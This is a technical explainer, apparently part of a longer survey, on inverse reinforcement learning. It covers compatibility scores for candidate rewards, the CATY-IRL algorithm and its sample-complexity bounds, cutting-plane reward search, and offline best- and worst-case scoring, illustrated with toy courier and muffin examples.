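The lower bound on learning the feasible set relied on the steady courier, who takes the road in all S equally likely villages, and the odd courier, who takes the track in one of them. With the road worth θ and the track 0, their scores are:

| | Steady courier | Odd courier |
|---|---|---|
| θ > 0 | 0 | θ/S |
| θ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ < 0 | −θ | −θ(S − 1)/S |

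For every θ, the two scores differ by |θ|/S, at most 1/S. With 1,000 villages, a learner that misses the odd village and assumes a steady courier still gets every score right to within 0.001, whereas the same mistake changes the feasible set abruptly.

The figure of 1/S depends on the uniform start. If the courier starts in the odd village with probability q, her choice there changes the score by q|θ|. When q = ½ this change is large, but she also starts there on about half the days, so a learner who watches her will soon see what she chooses. The probability that n recorded days all miss the village is (1 − q)^n. The states that can change the score a lot are therefore the ones that appear often in the demonstrations.

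This holds well beyond the villages. The first part of the score, J*(r), has nothing to do with the expert. Her policy enters only through J^E(r), an average return, which is linear in the occupancy measure. If π and π' are two possible expert policies, then

|C_π(r) − C_π'(r)| = |J^π(r) − J^π'(r)| ≤ Σ_h ‖d_h^π − d_h^π'‖_1,

where the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences over all state-action pairs. The inequality holds for every reward with entries between −1 and 1, so one bound covers them all. In the villages, the odd choice moves a probability of 1/S from the road to the track, which makes the right-hand side 2/S. The actual change is at most half of that, because the track is always worth 0.

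In a longer problem, suppose the expert reaches some state at step h with probability q. If we change only her action there, the score changes by at most 2q(H − h + 1). An error about her action therefore has little effect if she rarely visits the state, and no effect if she never visits it.

The same argument covers imperfect experts, since the distance from a number to a fixed interval changes by no more than the number does.

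A learner can estimate the expert's average return from recorded days without seeing her act in every state. It can compute the optimal return, J*(r), by planning, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the linear MDP assumption does help. The unknown policy and the unknown environment thus become separate estimation problems.

The lower bound still holds, however. At Δ = 0 the compatible set is the feasible set, and a learner that must decide whether θ = 1 scores exactly 0 or 1/S still has to find the odd village. Finding it from recorded trips takes a number of days proportional to S. The score helps because the learner can stop at an estimate such as "at most 0.01".

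This also explains why scoring can succeed despite the 2025 paper's lower bound for experts with a loss between 0 and U, whose feasible set is also R_U. That bound applies to learners that must return a set within any required distance of the true one. A learner that estimates scores only has to get each score nearly right, so it is allowed to put rewards close to the threshold on the wrong side.

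### The zero reward and the problem of scale

Constant rewards, including the zero reward, still fit every expert with a score of 0. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shares this limitation with the feasible set, but it lets the user restrict the rewards to a chosen class, which can exclude the useless ones.

With a positive threshold, any reward passes if it is scaled down enough, because multiplying a reward by a positive number α multiplies its score by α. The feasible set does not have this problem. The reversed reward scores 2, but multiplying it by 0.005 gives (−0.005, −0.005, 0.005), which scores 0.01. This scaled reward passes the same threshold as the near miss, although it still ranks the soup first. Every reward whose entries are all within Δ/(2H) of zero passes, whatever preferences it represents.

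A reviewer of the 2024 paper raised a version of this objection, asking why two rewards should differ in compatibility when one is exactly twice the other and both represent the same preferences. Lazzati and colleagues reply that the answer depends on what the numbers stand for. If the agent really receives the reward, as it would with money, the scale is part of the problem and a loss of 0.01 has a definite meaning. If the reward only represents an order of preference, rescaling can make any policy "within 0.01 of optimal", so that threshold has no fixed meaning. They conclude that one should compare scores only between rewards of the same scale.

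The reply is sound, but it means that rewards need a common scale before one threshold can be applied to a whole class of them, since doing so implicitly compares them all. Kim and colleagues make the entries of a reward sum to 1 for this purpose, but this isn't enough. Adding a constant to every entry leaves the score unchanged, so most of the fixed total can go into a constant that has no effect on anyone's choices. For example, the reward (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) sums to 1 and ranks the three foods exactly as the reversed reward does, but it scores only 0.01.

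Fixing the lowest entry at −1 and the highest at 1 works better. In the muffin example, this excludes constant rewards and all shrunken copies of the reversed reward. But in a larger environment, a reward can still meet the requirement by having its two extreme entries in states that policies hardly ever reach and staying close to zero everywhere else.

### Measuring the loss as a ratio

An appendix to the 2024 paper considers a multiplicative score for non-negative rewards,

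F(r) = J^E(r) / J*(r),

where 1 is a perfect fit and, by convention, F(r) = 0 if J*(r) = 0. Scaling a reward leaves this ratio unchanged, and the zero reward now gets the worst value instead of the best. But adding a constant to the reward does change the ratio. The reward (0, 0, 1) has the same preferences as the reversed reward and a ratio of 0. So does (0.98, 0.98, 1), with a ratio of 0.98. A constant positive reward still gets a perfect 1.

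Lazzati and colleagues show that no useful formula that depends only on J^E(r) and J*(r) is unaffected by both scaling and shifting the reward. The two returns are 0.99 and 1 under the near miss, and −1 and 1 under the reversed reward. Multiplying the first pair by 200 and subtracting 199 gives the second, so a formula unaffected by scaling and shifting must give both rewards the same score. The same kind of calculation works for any two pairs in which the expert does worse than the optimum. Such a formula can therefore show only whether she is optimal, which is the yes-or-no test the score was meant to replace.

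The proof does not rule out formulas that use a third number, such as the score divided by the difference between the best and worst returns that any policy can earn under r. This formula gives the near miss 0.01/2 = 0.005 and the reversed reward 2/2 = 1, and scaling or shifting the reward does not change these values. The worst return is no harder to compute than the best, since it equals −J*(−r). For a constant reward the formula gives 0/0, so the user would have to exclude such rewards.

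Lazzati and colleagues keep the additive score because most of the reinforcement learning literature uses it and it is simpler to analyse. A stronger reason is that dividing the expert's return by the best return can undo the continuity argument. Suppose rewards may differ between villages, and consider a reward that gives 1 for taking the road in the odd village and 0 for everything else. The best return is then 1/S. The steady courier earns this and has a ratio of 1, while the odd courier earns nothing and has a ratio of 0. Their additive scores are 0 and 1/S. So the ratio jumps just as the feasible set does, and a learner with only recorded trips again needs a number of days proportional to S to tell the two couriers apart. Dividing by the range of returns has the same effect, because that range is also 1/S.

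How much this matters depends on the class of rewards. In the original example all villages share one θ, and for any positive θ the odd courier loses a fraction 1/S of the range, so dividing does no harm. Dividing does harm when the class contains rewards that matter only in rare states. For those rewards the additive score is close to 0 whatever the expert does, so it needs little data but gives little information about those rewards.

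### Actions the expert did not take

A third wrong guess about the muffin eater assigns a reward of 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup. Under this guess she hates the cake and loves the soup, which is much further from the truth than the near miss. Its score is also 0.01, because the score is just the difference in reward between the muffin and the best alternative, whichever alternative that is.

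Lazzati and colleagues reply that the demonstrations contain no information about the cake or the soup, since the expert always eats the muffin. Separating the two guesses would require information from another source. The feasible set can't separate such cases either, since the reward (1, −1, 0.99) is feasible although it puts the soup far above the cake. A low score therefore does not make a reward safe to optimise. An agent that maximised the third guess would choose the soup and lose 2 under the true reward.

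The 2024 paper acknowledges one exception to the claim that demonstrations reveal nothing about other policies. By the inequality above, a policy whose occupancy measure is within ε of the expert's earns a return within ε of hers under every reward, including the true one. If she is optimal, a courier who takes the track one day in a thousand must be nearly optimal too. Because this holds under every reward, it does not help to choose between rewards.

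Other demonstrators can supply the missing information. Suppose a friend with the same tastes eats the cake, and the observer knows that this choice is at most 0.05 worse than optimal for the friend. Under the third guess it would be 2 worse, so the observer can discard that reward, but not the near miss. The soup's reward is still unknown because nobody has eaten it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* shows that an additional expert can narrow the feasible set by behaving differently from the optimal one, but sometimes leaves it unchanged.

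Kim and colleagues prove that a new, imperfect demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if her declared maximum loss is below α/N, where N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of her time that she spends outside them. If the earlier demonstrators visited 10,000 pairs and she spends a tenth of her time elsewhere, the guarantee requires a declared loss below 0.00001. The bound is this strict because the entries of a reward sum to 1, so in a large environment most of them are tiny. A demonstrator who doesn't meet it may still shrink the set.

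Kim and colleagues tested the approach on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that carry a traveller from one square to another. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about a single portal and otherwise followed the best route that ignores portals. The researchers allowed each demonstrator a loss of 0.1, then picked the reward that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy. They then calculated how much the truly optimal policy, which none of the demonstrators followed, would lose under that reward, which is the non-compatibility score with the optimal policy as the expert. Averaged over 20 random maps, the score fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while a maximum-entropy method's score fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

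A constant reward would have scored a perfect 0 on this measure, so a low score is informative only if the method cannot return a constant reward. The selection rule prevents that here, because a constant reward gives the demonstrators no advantage over the baseline.

People rarely know how much reward a demonstrator loses through mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest using the declared losses to set how strict the constraints are, starting with large values and lowering them gradually while checking how well the learned reward performs on validation data.

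## Testing rewards one at a time with the CATY-IRL algorithm

The non-compatibility score depends on the environment's transitions and the expert's average return, and a learner knows neither in advance. In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues introduced CATY-IRL (for "compatibility for IRL"), an algorithm that estimates the score from data. It takes one candidate reward at a time and classifies it as compatible or not, rather than producing the whole compatible set.

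### The IRL classification problem

An instance of the IRL classification problem consists of an environment without a reward, an expert, a class 𝓡 of rewards and a threshold Δ. Given any reward r in 𝓡, the algorithm must output "yes" if C(r) ≤ Δ and "no" otherwise. The class can contain every possible reward, only rewards that are linear in some features, or a short list that a designer wants to check. A user who knows something about the expert's goals can use that knowledge to choose the class.

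CATY-IRL has the same two phases as reward-free exploration. In the first, the learner explores the environment and also has a batch of recorded expert trajectories. It knows the class of possible rewards but not which one it will have to judge. In the second, it receives a reward and must judge it from the stored data.

The algorithm does this by computing an estimate Ĉ(r) of the score. It is (ε,δ)-PAC if

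P( sup_{r∈𝓡} |C(r) − Ĉ(r)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The criterion applies to the estimated scores, so the yes-or-no answer can still be wrong for a reward whose score is close to the threshold. Because of the supremum, one dataset has to work for every reward in the class at once.

### Choosing the cut-off

The algorithm compares Ĉ(r) with a cut-off η, which need not equal Δ. Write R̂_η for the set of rewards it accepts, those with Ĉ(r) ≤ η. Suppose that every estimate is within ε of the true score. If Ĉ(r) is at most Δ − ε, then C(r) is at most Δ. If C(r) is at most Δ, then Ĉ(r) is at most Δ + ε. Therefore

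R̂_{Δ−ε} ⊆ R_Δ ⊆ R̂_{Δ+ε}.

The true compatible set lies between two sets that the learner can test. The same reasoning gives a guarantee for each choice of cut-off:

| Cut-off η | Accepts every reward with a score up to | Rejects every reward with a score above |
|---|---|---|
| Δ − ε | Δ − 2ε | Δ |
| Δ | Δ − ε | Δ + ε |
| Δ + ε | Δ | Δ + 2ε |

A designer who plans to train an agent on an accepted reward would choose the low cut-off, which accepts no reward that scores above Δ but may reject some that qualify. Someone who mainly wants to avoid rejecting the expert's true reward would choose the high cut-off. With Δ = 0 and η = ε, the algorithm then accepts every reward in the feasible set and possibly some others that score no more than 2ε.

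At Δ = 0, the low cut-off would be −ε. True scores are never negative, so an estimate within ε of the truth cannot fall below −ε, and the algorithm would reject practically every reward. A learner with estimated scores can therefore rule out a reward or establish that it scores at most 2ε, but it cannot confirm that the reward is exactly feasible.

### The steps of CATY-IRL

1. Run a reward-free exploration algorithm in the environment and store the transitions. The expert's trips play no part in this step.
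2. Take the candidate reward r, add up its entries along each recorded expert trip, and average the totals. This gives Ĵ^E(r).
3. Use the stored transitions to plan for r, as if r were the reward of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. This gives an estimate Ĵ*(r) of the highest return.
4. Subtract to get Ĉ(r) = Ĵ*(r) − Ĵ^E(r).
5. Answer yes if Ĉ(r) ≤ η, and no otherwise.

Only the first step needs the environment, and the learner runs it once. Every later candidate costs some computation but no new data.

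Suppose an observer of the courier explores and estimates that the track leads to the town with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.5. The observer tests the marsh reward, which gives 1 for selling in the marsh and 0 for everything else. None of the recorded trips goes to the marsh, so Ĵ^E is 0. In the estimated environment the track reaches the marsh with probability 0.4, so Ĵ* is 0.4. The estimated score is therefore 0.4, while the true score is 0.5, and the algorithm rejects the reward at any cut-off below 0.4.

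The proof that the algorithm is PAC splits the error as the algorithm splits the score. If Ĵ*(r) and Ĵ^E(r) are each within ε/2 of their true values for every reward in the class, their difference is within ε of the true difference. If each estimate fails with probability at most δ/2, the probability that either fails is at most δ. For an imperfect expert with a loss between L and U, step 4 instead uses the distance from the estimated difference to the interval [L, U]. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) get the same guarantees for this case with no extra data.

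### Exploring without a reward

Step 3 works for every candidate only if the stored transitions cover every place that some good policy might visit. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, describe the ideal way to collect such data in a small environment as an optimisation problem. The explorer should follow the policy whose occupancy measure d* makes the sum of log d*_h(s,a) over all states, actions and steps as large as possible. The logarithm heavily penalises leaving any combination almost unvisited. For this choice, every policy π satisfies

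Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d_h^π(s,a) / d*_h(s,a) ≤ SAH.

A large ratio would mean that π often visits a place that the explorer rarely visits, and the inequality limits how much any policy can do this.

In the courier's world, the solution is to take the road on a third of the days and the track on the other two thirds, and to sell and rest equally often on arrival. The explorer then reaches the marsh on a third of the days, compared with a quarter if she chose between road and track by coin flip. The sum of ratios is 6 for every policy, which is the number of state-action pairs she can reach, so the exploration covers every policy equally well. Finding d* requires the transition probabilities, which the explorer is still learning, so practical algorithms approximate d* as they explore.

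In small environments, CATY-IRL uses an existing algorithm, RF-Express, for this step. It then computes the exact best return in the estimated environment by working backward from the last step.

For linear MDPs, CATY-IRL uses RFLin, an algorithm designed for feature vectors in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022). RFLin cannot visit every state, so it tries to cover every direction in feature space. It measures how poorly the data cover a vector φ by computing φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the vectors seen so far. It repeatedly constructs a reward that is high where this value is high, and learns to collect that reward.

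RFLin saves effort on directions that are hard to reach. If no policy reaches a group of directions with probability above about 2^{−i}, the algorithm allows an error larger by a factor of 2^i. The two factors cancel, so every group adds about the same amount to the final error. Given a reward, the planning stage fits action values by least squares, again backward from the last step, and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

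With high probability, that bonus makes the estimate of J*(r) too high. In linear MDPs, the planning error therefore only raises the estimated score, so it can make CATY-IRL reject a good reward but not accept a bad one. The error in the expert's average can still raise or lower the score.

### How many demonstrations are enough

For a single reward, the answer follows from a standard bound on averages, Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1, so that the total along a trip lies between 0 and H. The average over n independent trips then misses the expert's true return by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/(2H²)). This is at most δ/2 once

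n ≥ (2H²/ε²) · ln(4/δ).

With one step and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 800 × ln 80, or about 3,500 trips. The number of states does not appear. For rewards between −1 and 1, the totals spread over twice the range and the learner needs four times as many trips, about 14,000. (The 2025 proof uses the smaller constant although its rewards run from −1 to 1, which does not affect the rate.)

In the village example, the road has reward θ and the track has reward 0, so the courier's average return is θ times the share of days on which she takes the road. After 3,500 recorded days, the observer knows that share to within 0.025 with probability above 97%, and so knows her return to within 0.025 for every θ between −1 and 1. The best possible return is the larger of θ and 0. If there are a million villages, the observer has seen her in fewer than 0.4% of them but can still score every reward in the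 class. Learning the feasible set would have required asking in nearly all of them.

In general, the expert's return under a linear reward with parameters θ_h is

J^E(r) = Σ_h ⟨θ_h, ψ_h⟩,

where ψ_h is the average feature vector of the pairs she visits at step h. The learner replaces ψ_h with the average ψ̂_h over its n recorded trips. In the villages, ψ is the share of days on the road. Since θ_h has length at most √d, the error for every reward at once is at most

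√d · Σ_h ‖ψ̂_h − ψ_h‖.

Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the average of n independent ones has an expected error of at most 1/√n, whatever the dimension. Over H steps the expected sum is at most H/√n. Replacing one trip with another changes the sum by at most 2H/n, and a standard inequality for such quantities (McDiarmid's) then limits the sum to H(1 + √(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Setting √d times this equal to ε/2 gives

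n = 4dH² · (1 + √(2 ln(2/δ)))² / ε².

The published rate is H³d·log(1/δ)/ε², which is larger by a factor of H. The published proofs also bound the error entry by entry, which works when every entry of θ_h lies between −1 and 1. The definition of a linear MDP allows entries up to √d, and bounding the length of the error vector also covers those.

If someone chooses the candidate reward after looking at the demonstrations, the guarantee has to hold for all rewards at once. Suppose rewards may differ freely between villages, and an observer with 3,500 recorded days tests the reward that assigns 1 to every choice in the record and −1 to everything else. The recorded average is 1, but if there are a million villages, the courier's true return is about −0.99, because she nearly always starts in a village that is not in the record. The single-reward bound does not apply because the reward was built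 from the data. This is why the published rate for tabular MDPs with unrestricted rewards still grows with S. Limiting the class of rewards can make the number of demonstrations independent of S, but using the score alone does not.

### The published rates

Lazzati and colleagues prove the following rates, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for environments with a single starting state. In the middle row, the transitions are unrestricted but the rewards are linear in d known features.

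| Environment | Expert demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Tabular, linear rewards | H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Linear MDP | H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

The middle row shows that with linear rewards alone, the number of demonstrations needed no longer depends on S, but the amount of exploration still does unless the transitions are linear too.

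In tabular environments, the learner needs fewer episodes when the list of candidate rewards is short. It can explore separately for each reward, using about H³SA·|𝓡|·log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε² episodes in total, where |𝓡| is the number of rewards. This improves on the general rate as long as |𝓡|·log(|𝓡|/δ) is below S + log(1/δ). For longer lists, Ridel and Cohen do better by collecting one dataset that suits any reward from a known class whose size is polynomial in S, A and H. This takes about H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε episodes. As ε shrinks, the first term dominates, and the number of episodes no longer grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

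### Independence from S does not mean cheap

Take a linear MDP with H = 10 steps and d = 20 features, and ask for ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. This is modest accuracy, since scores can range from 0 to 20. By the formula derived above, about 110,000 demonstrations are enough. The exploration rate is

10⁵ × 20 × (20 + ln 20) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁷ episodes,

before constants and logarithms. The constants include at least a factor of 16, because planning may use only half of ε, and RFLin expects rewards between 0 and 1, which halves the allowed error again.

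The stated rate also leaves out a second term from the theorem of Wagenmaker and colleagues, d^{9/2}H⁶·log⁴(1/δ)/ε, which Lazzati and colleagues drop because it grows only as 1/ε. In this example the second term is about 5.8 × 10¹³, more than a million times the leading term. The leading term becomes larger only when ε falls below about 8 × 10⁻⁷, where both exceed 10¹⁹. A simulator that runs a thousand episodes a second would take about 13 hours for the leading term and 1,800 years for the second.

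With four actions, the leading terms of the tabular and linear-feature rates are equal at about 106 states. When the second term is included, the tabular rate is lower up to about 120,000 states. Linear features therefore improve this guarantee only in environments with more states than that, which include all continuous environments.

These numbers are upper bounds, and an actual run might need far fewer episodes. The two papers don't show how many, because neither reports any experiments. Lazzati and colleagues describe empirical validation as outside the scope of their work. The algorithm is feasible to run because it handles one reward at a time and the computing time of RFLin is polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and the number of actions. With infinitely many actions, a factor exponential in d replaces the dependence on their number.

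### What no algorithm can improve

In tabular environments, CATY-IRL needs close to the fewest exploration episodes possible. Lazzati and colleagues proved that any PAC algorithm for the classification problem needs at least on the order of H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes for a single reward, and H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² when the class contains every reward. CATY-IRL matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors.

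The bound for a single reward uses an environment in which the agent can wait at the start and then walk down a branching tree of states. At the end of each branch it takes an action, which leads to a good state or a bad one. Of the roughly HSA combinations of arrival time, branch and action, one is slightly more likely than the rest to lead to the good state. An agent that reaches the good state early can collect reward there for about H steps, so a difference in probability of about ε/H is enough to change the best return by ε. Detecting a difference that small takes about H²/ε² attempts per combination, or about H³SA/ε² in total.

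The expert in this environment goes straight to a separate state and stays there, so her demonstrations contain no information about the tree. The bound holds even if the learner knows her occupancy measure exactly. Using the demonstrations to guide exploration therefore doesn't help in the worst case. This result applies only to exploration, and the papers give no matching lower bound for the number of demonstrations.

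A similar construction gives the same lower bound for reward-free exploration, a factor of H above the best previous one. In 2026, Ridel and Cohen proved a bound of the same order, H³S²A/ε², settling a conjecture by other researchers, and their comparison of known bounds does not list the 2024 result. Since one exploration strategy is optimal for both problems, Lazzati and colleagues propose a general problem called objective-free exploration, in which a learner explores once, before the kind of task is specified. Another candidate task is imitation from observation, where the learner sees the states an expert visits but not the expert's actions.

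For linear MDPs there is no such lower bound. Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that the factor d² is unavoidable even for a single reward, because Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that finding a near-optimal policy for one known reward takes at least on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes. In the example above, this is 40,000 episodes, a thousandth of the leading term of the upper bound. The difference comes from the powers of H, and Wagenmaker and colleagues believe that neither their upper bound nor their lower bound has the right power of H.

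Proving the conjecture would take an additional argument, because testing a reward only requires estimating the highest return, which might be easier than finding a policy that achieves it. If the conjecture is right, restricting the test to a short list of candidate rewards would save few samples in a linear MDP, unlike in the tabular case, where testing a single reward takes a factor of S fewer samples than covering the class of all rewards.

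Some later work improves exploration without changing the rate. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes an algorithm that reaches d²H⁵/ε² in only H batches. It keeps its exploration policy fixed during each batch of episodes and updates it between batches. This would suit a robot or a clinic, where every policy change may need new checks.

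### Which other environments qualify

The five steps are not specific to linear MDPs, so the same template can work for other classes of environments. Lazzati and colleagues give two conditions. First, the class must have a reward-free exploration algorithm that estimates J*(r) accurately for every candidate reward, using a number of episodes polynomial in the dimensions of the problem. Second, a number of demonstrations also polynomial in those dimensions must be enough to estimate J^E(r) for every candidate.

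The first condition is slightly stronger than the standard guarantee of reward-free exploration, which is a near-optimal policy. CATY-IRL needs an estimate of that policy's expected return. The algorithms it uses all compute this estimate as they run. With an algorithm that didn't, the learner could run the policy for more episodes and average the returns.

Kernel methods are the most promising recent candidates. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and the learner predicts the value of a new pair from the values of similar ones. This is equivalent to a linear model with infinitely many features of decreasing importance. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) assume that the transition probabilities are smooth as measured by such a kernel. If the learner can query any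 pair, their algorithm always queries the one whose prediction is most uncertain. Otherwise, it plans a route to uncertain pairs, which increases the number of samples needed by a factor of H.

If the importance of the m-th feature falls as m^{−p} for some p > 1, the algorithm needs about

H · (H³/ε)^{2 + 2/(p−1)}

episodes. An earlier analysis gave no finite bound for many of these kernels. For the widely used Matérn kernels, the exponent is 2 + D/ν, where D is the number of measurements that describe a state-action pair and ν sets the smoothness. Take H = 10, ε = 1 and ν = 2.5. With two measurements, the rate is about 2.5 × 10⁹ episodes, and with ten it is 10¹⁹. The number of states no longer matters, but the number of measurements matters a great deal, and a known lower bound for one-step problems implies that the dependence on ε cannot improve in general.

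The second condition fails if the class contains every bounded reward, because in a continuous environment someone can always build a reward around the recorded trips, as in the villages. It holds for rewards that are smooth in the sense of the kernel. Such a reward is an inner product with a feature vector, possibly infinitely long, and the derivation for linear rewards never used the number of features except to bound the length of θ_h by √d. If the kernel gives feature vectors of length at most 1 and the reward's own vectors have length at most B, the same argument requires

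4B²H² · (1 + √(2 ln(2/δ)))² / ε²

demonstrations.

So the template appears to extend to kernels, but Kayal and colleagues consider a single reward that the learner receives after exploring, and a guarantee for a whole class of rewards at once may require more samples. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also describes the kernel case as not fully resolved. The effective number of features depends on where the data come from, and it can differ between exploration and planning.

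### From testing rewards to finding one

CATY-IRL can only test rewards it is given. With H = 10 and d = 20, a linear reward has 200 parameters, and trying ten values for each would take 10²⁰⁰ tests. A practical search therefore has to use each rejection to narrow down which rewards to test next.

This is possible because the score is convex in r, meaning that its value halfway between two rewards is at most the average of its values at the two. J*(r) is the largest of the returns J^π(r) over all policies. Each of these returns is linear in r, and the largest of several linear functions is convex. Subtracting J^E(r), which is also linear, keeps the result convex. The compatible set is therefore convex too, so every weighted average of two rewards that pass the test also passes.

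Now suppose a reward r fails, and let π_r be the policy that planning found to be best for it. Every policy puts one linear constraint on the compatible rewards r', and the one from π_r is

Σ_h Σ_{s,a} ( d_h^{π_r}(s,a) − d_h^E(s,a) ) · r'_h(s,a) ≤ Δ.

The reward r violates this constraint, because for r the left-hand side is C(r). Each failed test thus removes a half-space of rewards. Methods that search this way are called cutting-plane methods. In the linear case, a cut involves only the difference between two sets of average features, ψ_h^{π_r} − ψ_h^E.

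The courier's marsh reward is an example. The best policy for it takes the track and sells wherever it ends, and the resulting cut is

r(track) − r(road) + ½·r(sell in marsh) − ½·r(sell in town) ≤ Δ.

The left-hand side is ½ for the marsh reward, so the cut excludes that reward for any Δ below ½. It is −½ for the sale reward and −1 for the track penalty, so the cut keeps both. The cut also excludes untested rewards, such as a reward of 1 for taking the track.

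CATY-IRL as published returns only a yes or a no, but its planning step also produces π_r. The learner can estimate the average features of π_r from the exploration data, or run the policy and average the features it observes, as it does for the expert. Because these averages are estimates, the learner should loosen each cut by the size of the error to avoid removing good rewards.

The number of tests then becomes manageable. If the learner always tests the centre of gravity of the remaining region, each cut removes at least 37% of the volume. If the region starts as a ball in 200 dimensions and the acceptable rewards contain a ball a hundredth as wide, about 2,000 tests are enough. Computing a centre of gravity in 200 dimensions is hard, so practical methods use approximations that need more cuts. All the tests can use the same exploration data, since the guarantee covers every linear reward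 at once.

The search needs a further condition, because the zero reward satisfies every cut and would end the search immediately. The condition must preserve convexity, so it can't fix the reward's lowest entry at −1 and its highest at 1. It can instead require the expert to earn at least a given amount more than some reference policy. This requirement is a linear inequality, and it excludes constant rewards and rewards that are close to zero everywhere. Kim and colleagues used a related idea when they picked the reward that most favoured their demonstrators over a baseline.

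The set of feasible rewards can also fail to be convex when the expert's loss is known to be at least some L > 0. Suppose the muffin eater always falls exactly 0.05 short of the best choice. Rewards of (0, 0.05, −1) and (0, −1, 0.05) for muffin, cake and soup both fit her behavior. Their average doesn't, because it makes the muffin the best option and her loss 0.

Apprenticeship learning has a different goal from CATY-IRL, which is to find a policy that performs as well as the expert under her unknown reward. In the max-margin method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced in 2004, the learner looks for the linear reward under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the largest margin. It plans for that reward, adds the resulting policy to the collection and repeats. Like a round of CATY-IRL with cuts, each round uses the expert's average features and requires solving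 one planning problem.

One can describe both searches as a game in which one player picks a policy π and the other picks a reward r, from a convex class that includes zero, to maximise J^E(r) − J^π(r). The policy player does best by matching the expert's average features, which keeps the difference at zero under every linear reward. Choosing r guarantees the reward player −C(r), which is at most zero and equals zero for any feasible reward, including the zero reward. Apprenticeship learning therefore determines how to behave without determining the reward. Lazzati and colleagues note that in many of these algorithms the reward is only a mathematical tool for finding a policy close to the expert's.

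## Learning from fixed data that covers part of the environment

CATY-IRL explores the environment before it evaluates a reward, but many applications don't allow this exploration. A helicopter that tries unfamiliar manoeuvres may crash, and a car may hurt someone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* also gives the examples of clinical trials and online education, where the environment contains real patients or students and accurate simulators are hard to build.

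In 2025 Lazzati and colleagues studied what a learner can do with two fixed batches of trajectories. The first comes from the expert. The second comes from a behaviour policy π^b, and the learner uses it to estimate the transitions. If only the expert's trajectories are available, they serve as both batches. The learner can still estimate the expert's return, J^E(r), by averaging over the expert's trajectories. But it may be unable to estimate the highest return, J*(r), because the best policy for r may use actions that neither batch contains.

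### A score that no amount of data can settle

The proof compares two environments that differ only in where one untried action leads. In the courier example, the track always leads to the town in the first environment and to the marsh in the second. All the recorded trips take the road, which leads to the town in both. The candidate reward is 1 for either action at the depot or in the marsh, and 0 in the town.

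The courier earns 1 in both environments. In the first, no policy earns more, so the reward scores 0. In the second, taking the track earns 2, so the same reward scores 1.

Both environments produce the same records, however many trips there are. A learner therefore has to give the same estimate in both, and any estimate is at least ½ away from 0 or from 1. Guessing at random doesn't help, because in at least one of the environments the guess is off by ½ or more at least half the time.

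### Best-case and worst-case scores

Since the data leave several transition models open, Lazzati and colleagues score the reward under all of them and keep the two extremes. Let 𝒵 be the set of state-action-step combinations that π^b visits with positive probability. Let P_𝒵 be the set of all transition models that match the true one on 𝒵 and do anything at all elsewhere. Then

C^b(r) = min over p' in P_𝒵 of C(r; p') and C^w(r) = max over p' in P_𝒵 of C(r; p'),

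where C(r; p') is the score that r would have if p' were the true model. The true model belongs to P_𝒵, so the true score lies between the best case C^b(r) and the worst case C^w(r).

Let R^b and R^w be the sets of rewards whose best-case and worst-case scores are zero. A reward with a worst-case score of zero also has a true score of zero, and a reward with a true score of zero also has a best-case score of zero. Hence

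R^w ⊆ R ⊆ R^b,

where R is the feasible set. (The 2025 paper prints these inclusions in reverse in one place.) With full coverage the three sets coincide.

Lazzati and colleagues had introduced the same two sets in *Offline Inverse RL*, calling them the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets, and proved that no learner can find tighter ones. This is because any reward outside R^w is infeasible in at least one environment that fits the data, so no learner can guarantee that it is feasible. Nor can a learner rule out a reward inside R^b, since it is feasible in at least one such environment.

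The table gives the scores when the only data are the courier's own trips and the observer knows that the track ends in the town or the marsh, but not how likely each is. The true probability of each is one half.

| Candidate reward | Best case | True score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale reward: 1 for selling in town | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest reward: 1 for resting in town | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marsh reward: 1 for selling in the marsh | 0 | ½ | 1 |
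| Track bonus: ½ for the track, 1 for selling in town | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The observer can certify the sale reward as feasible and rule out the rest reward, but cannot decide about the other two. Online exploration would have excluded the marsh reward and confirmed that the track bonus scores close to zero.

For an imperfect expert whose loss lies between L and U, the best-case score is the gap, if any, between the range of possible losses and the interval [L, U]. The worst-case score is the distance from [L, U] to the farthest point of that range. Under the marsh reward, the courier's loss could be anything from 0 to 1. If the observer knows it lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the best-case score is 0 and the worst-case score is 0.7.

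### The steps of CATY-OFF-IRL

CATY-OFF-IRL, the offline version of CATY-IRL, estimates both scores in a tabular MDP.

1. Average the candidate reward along the expert's recorded trips. This gives Ĵ^E(r).
2. Mark every combination of state, action and step that appears in the behaviour data as covered, and estimate its transition probabilities from the recorded frequencies.
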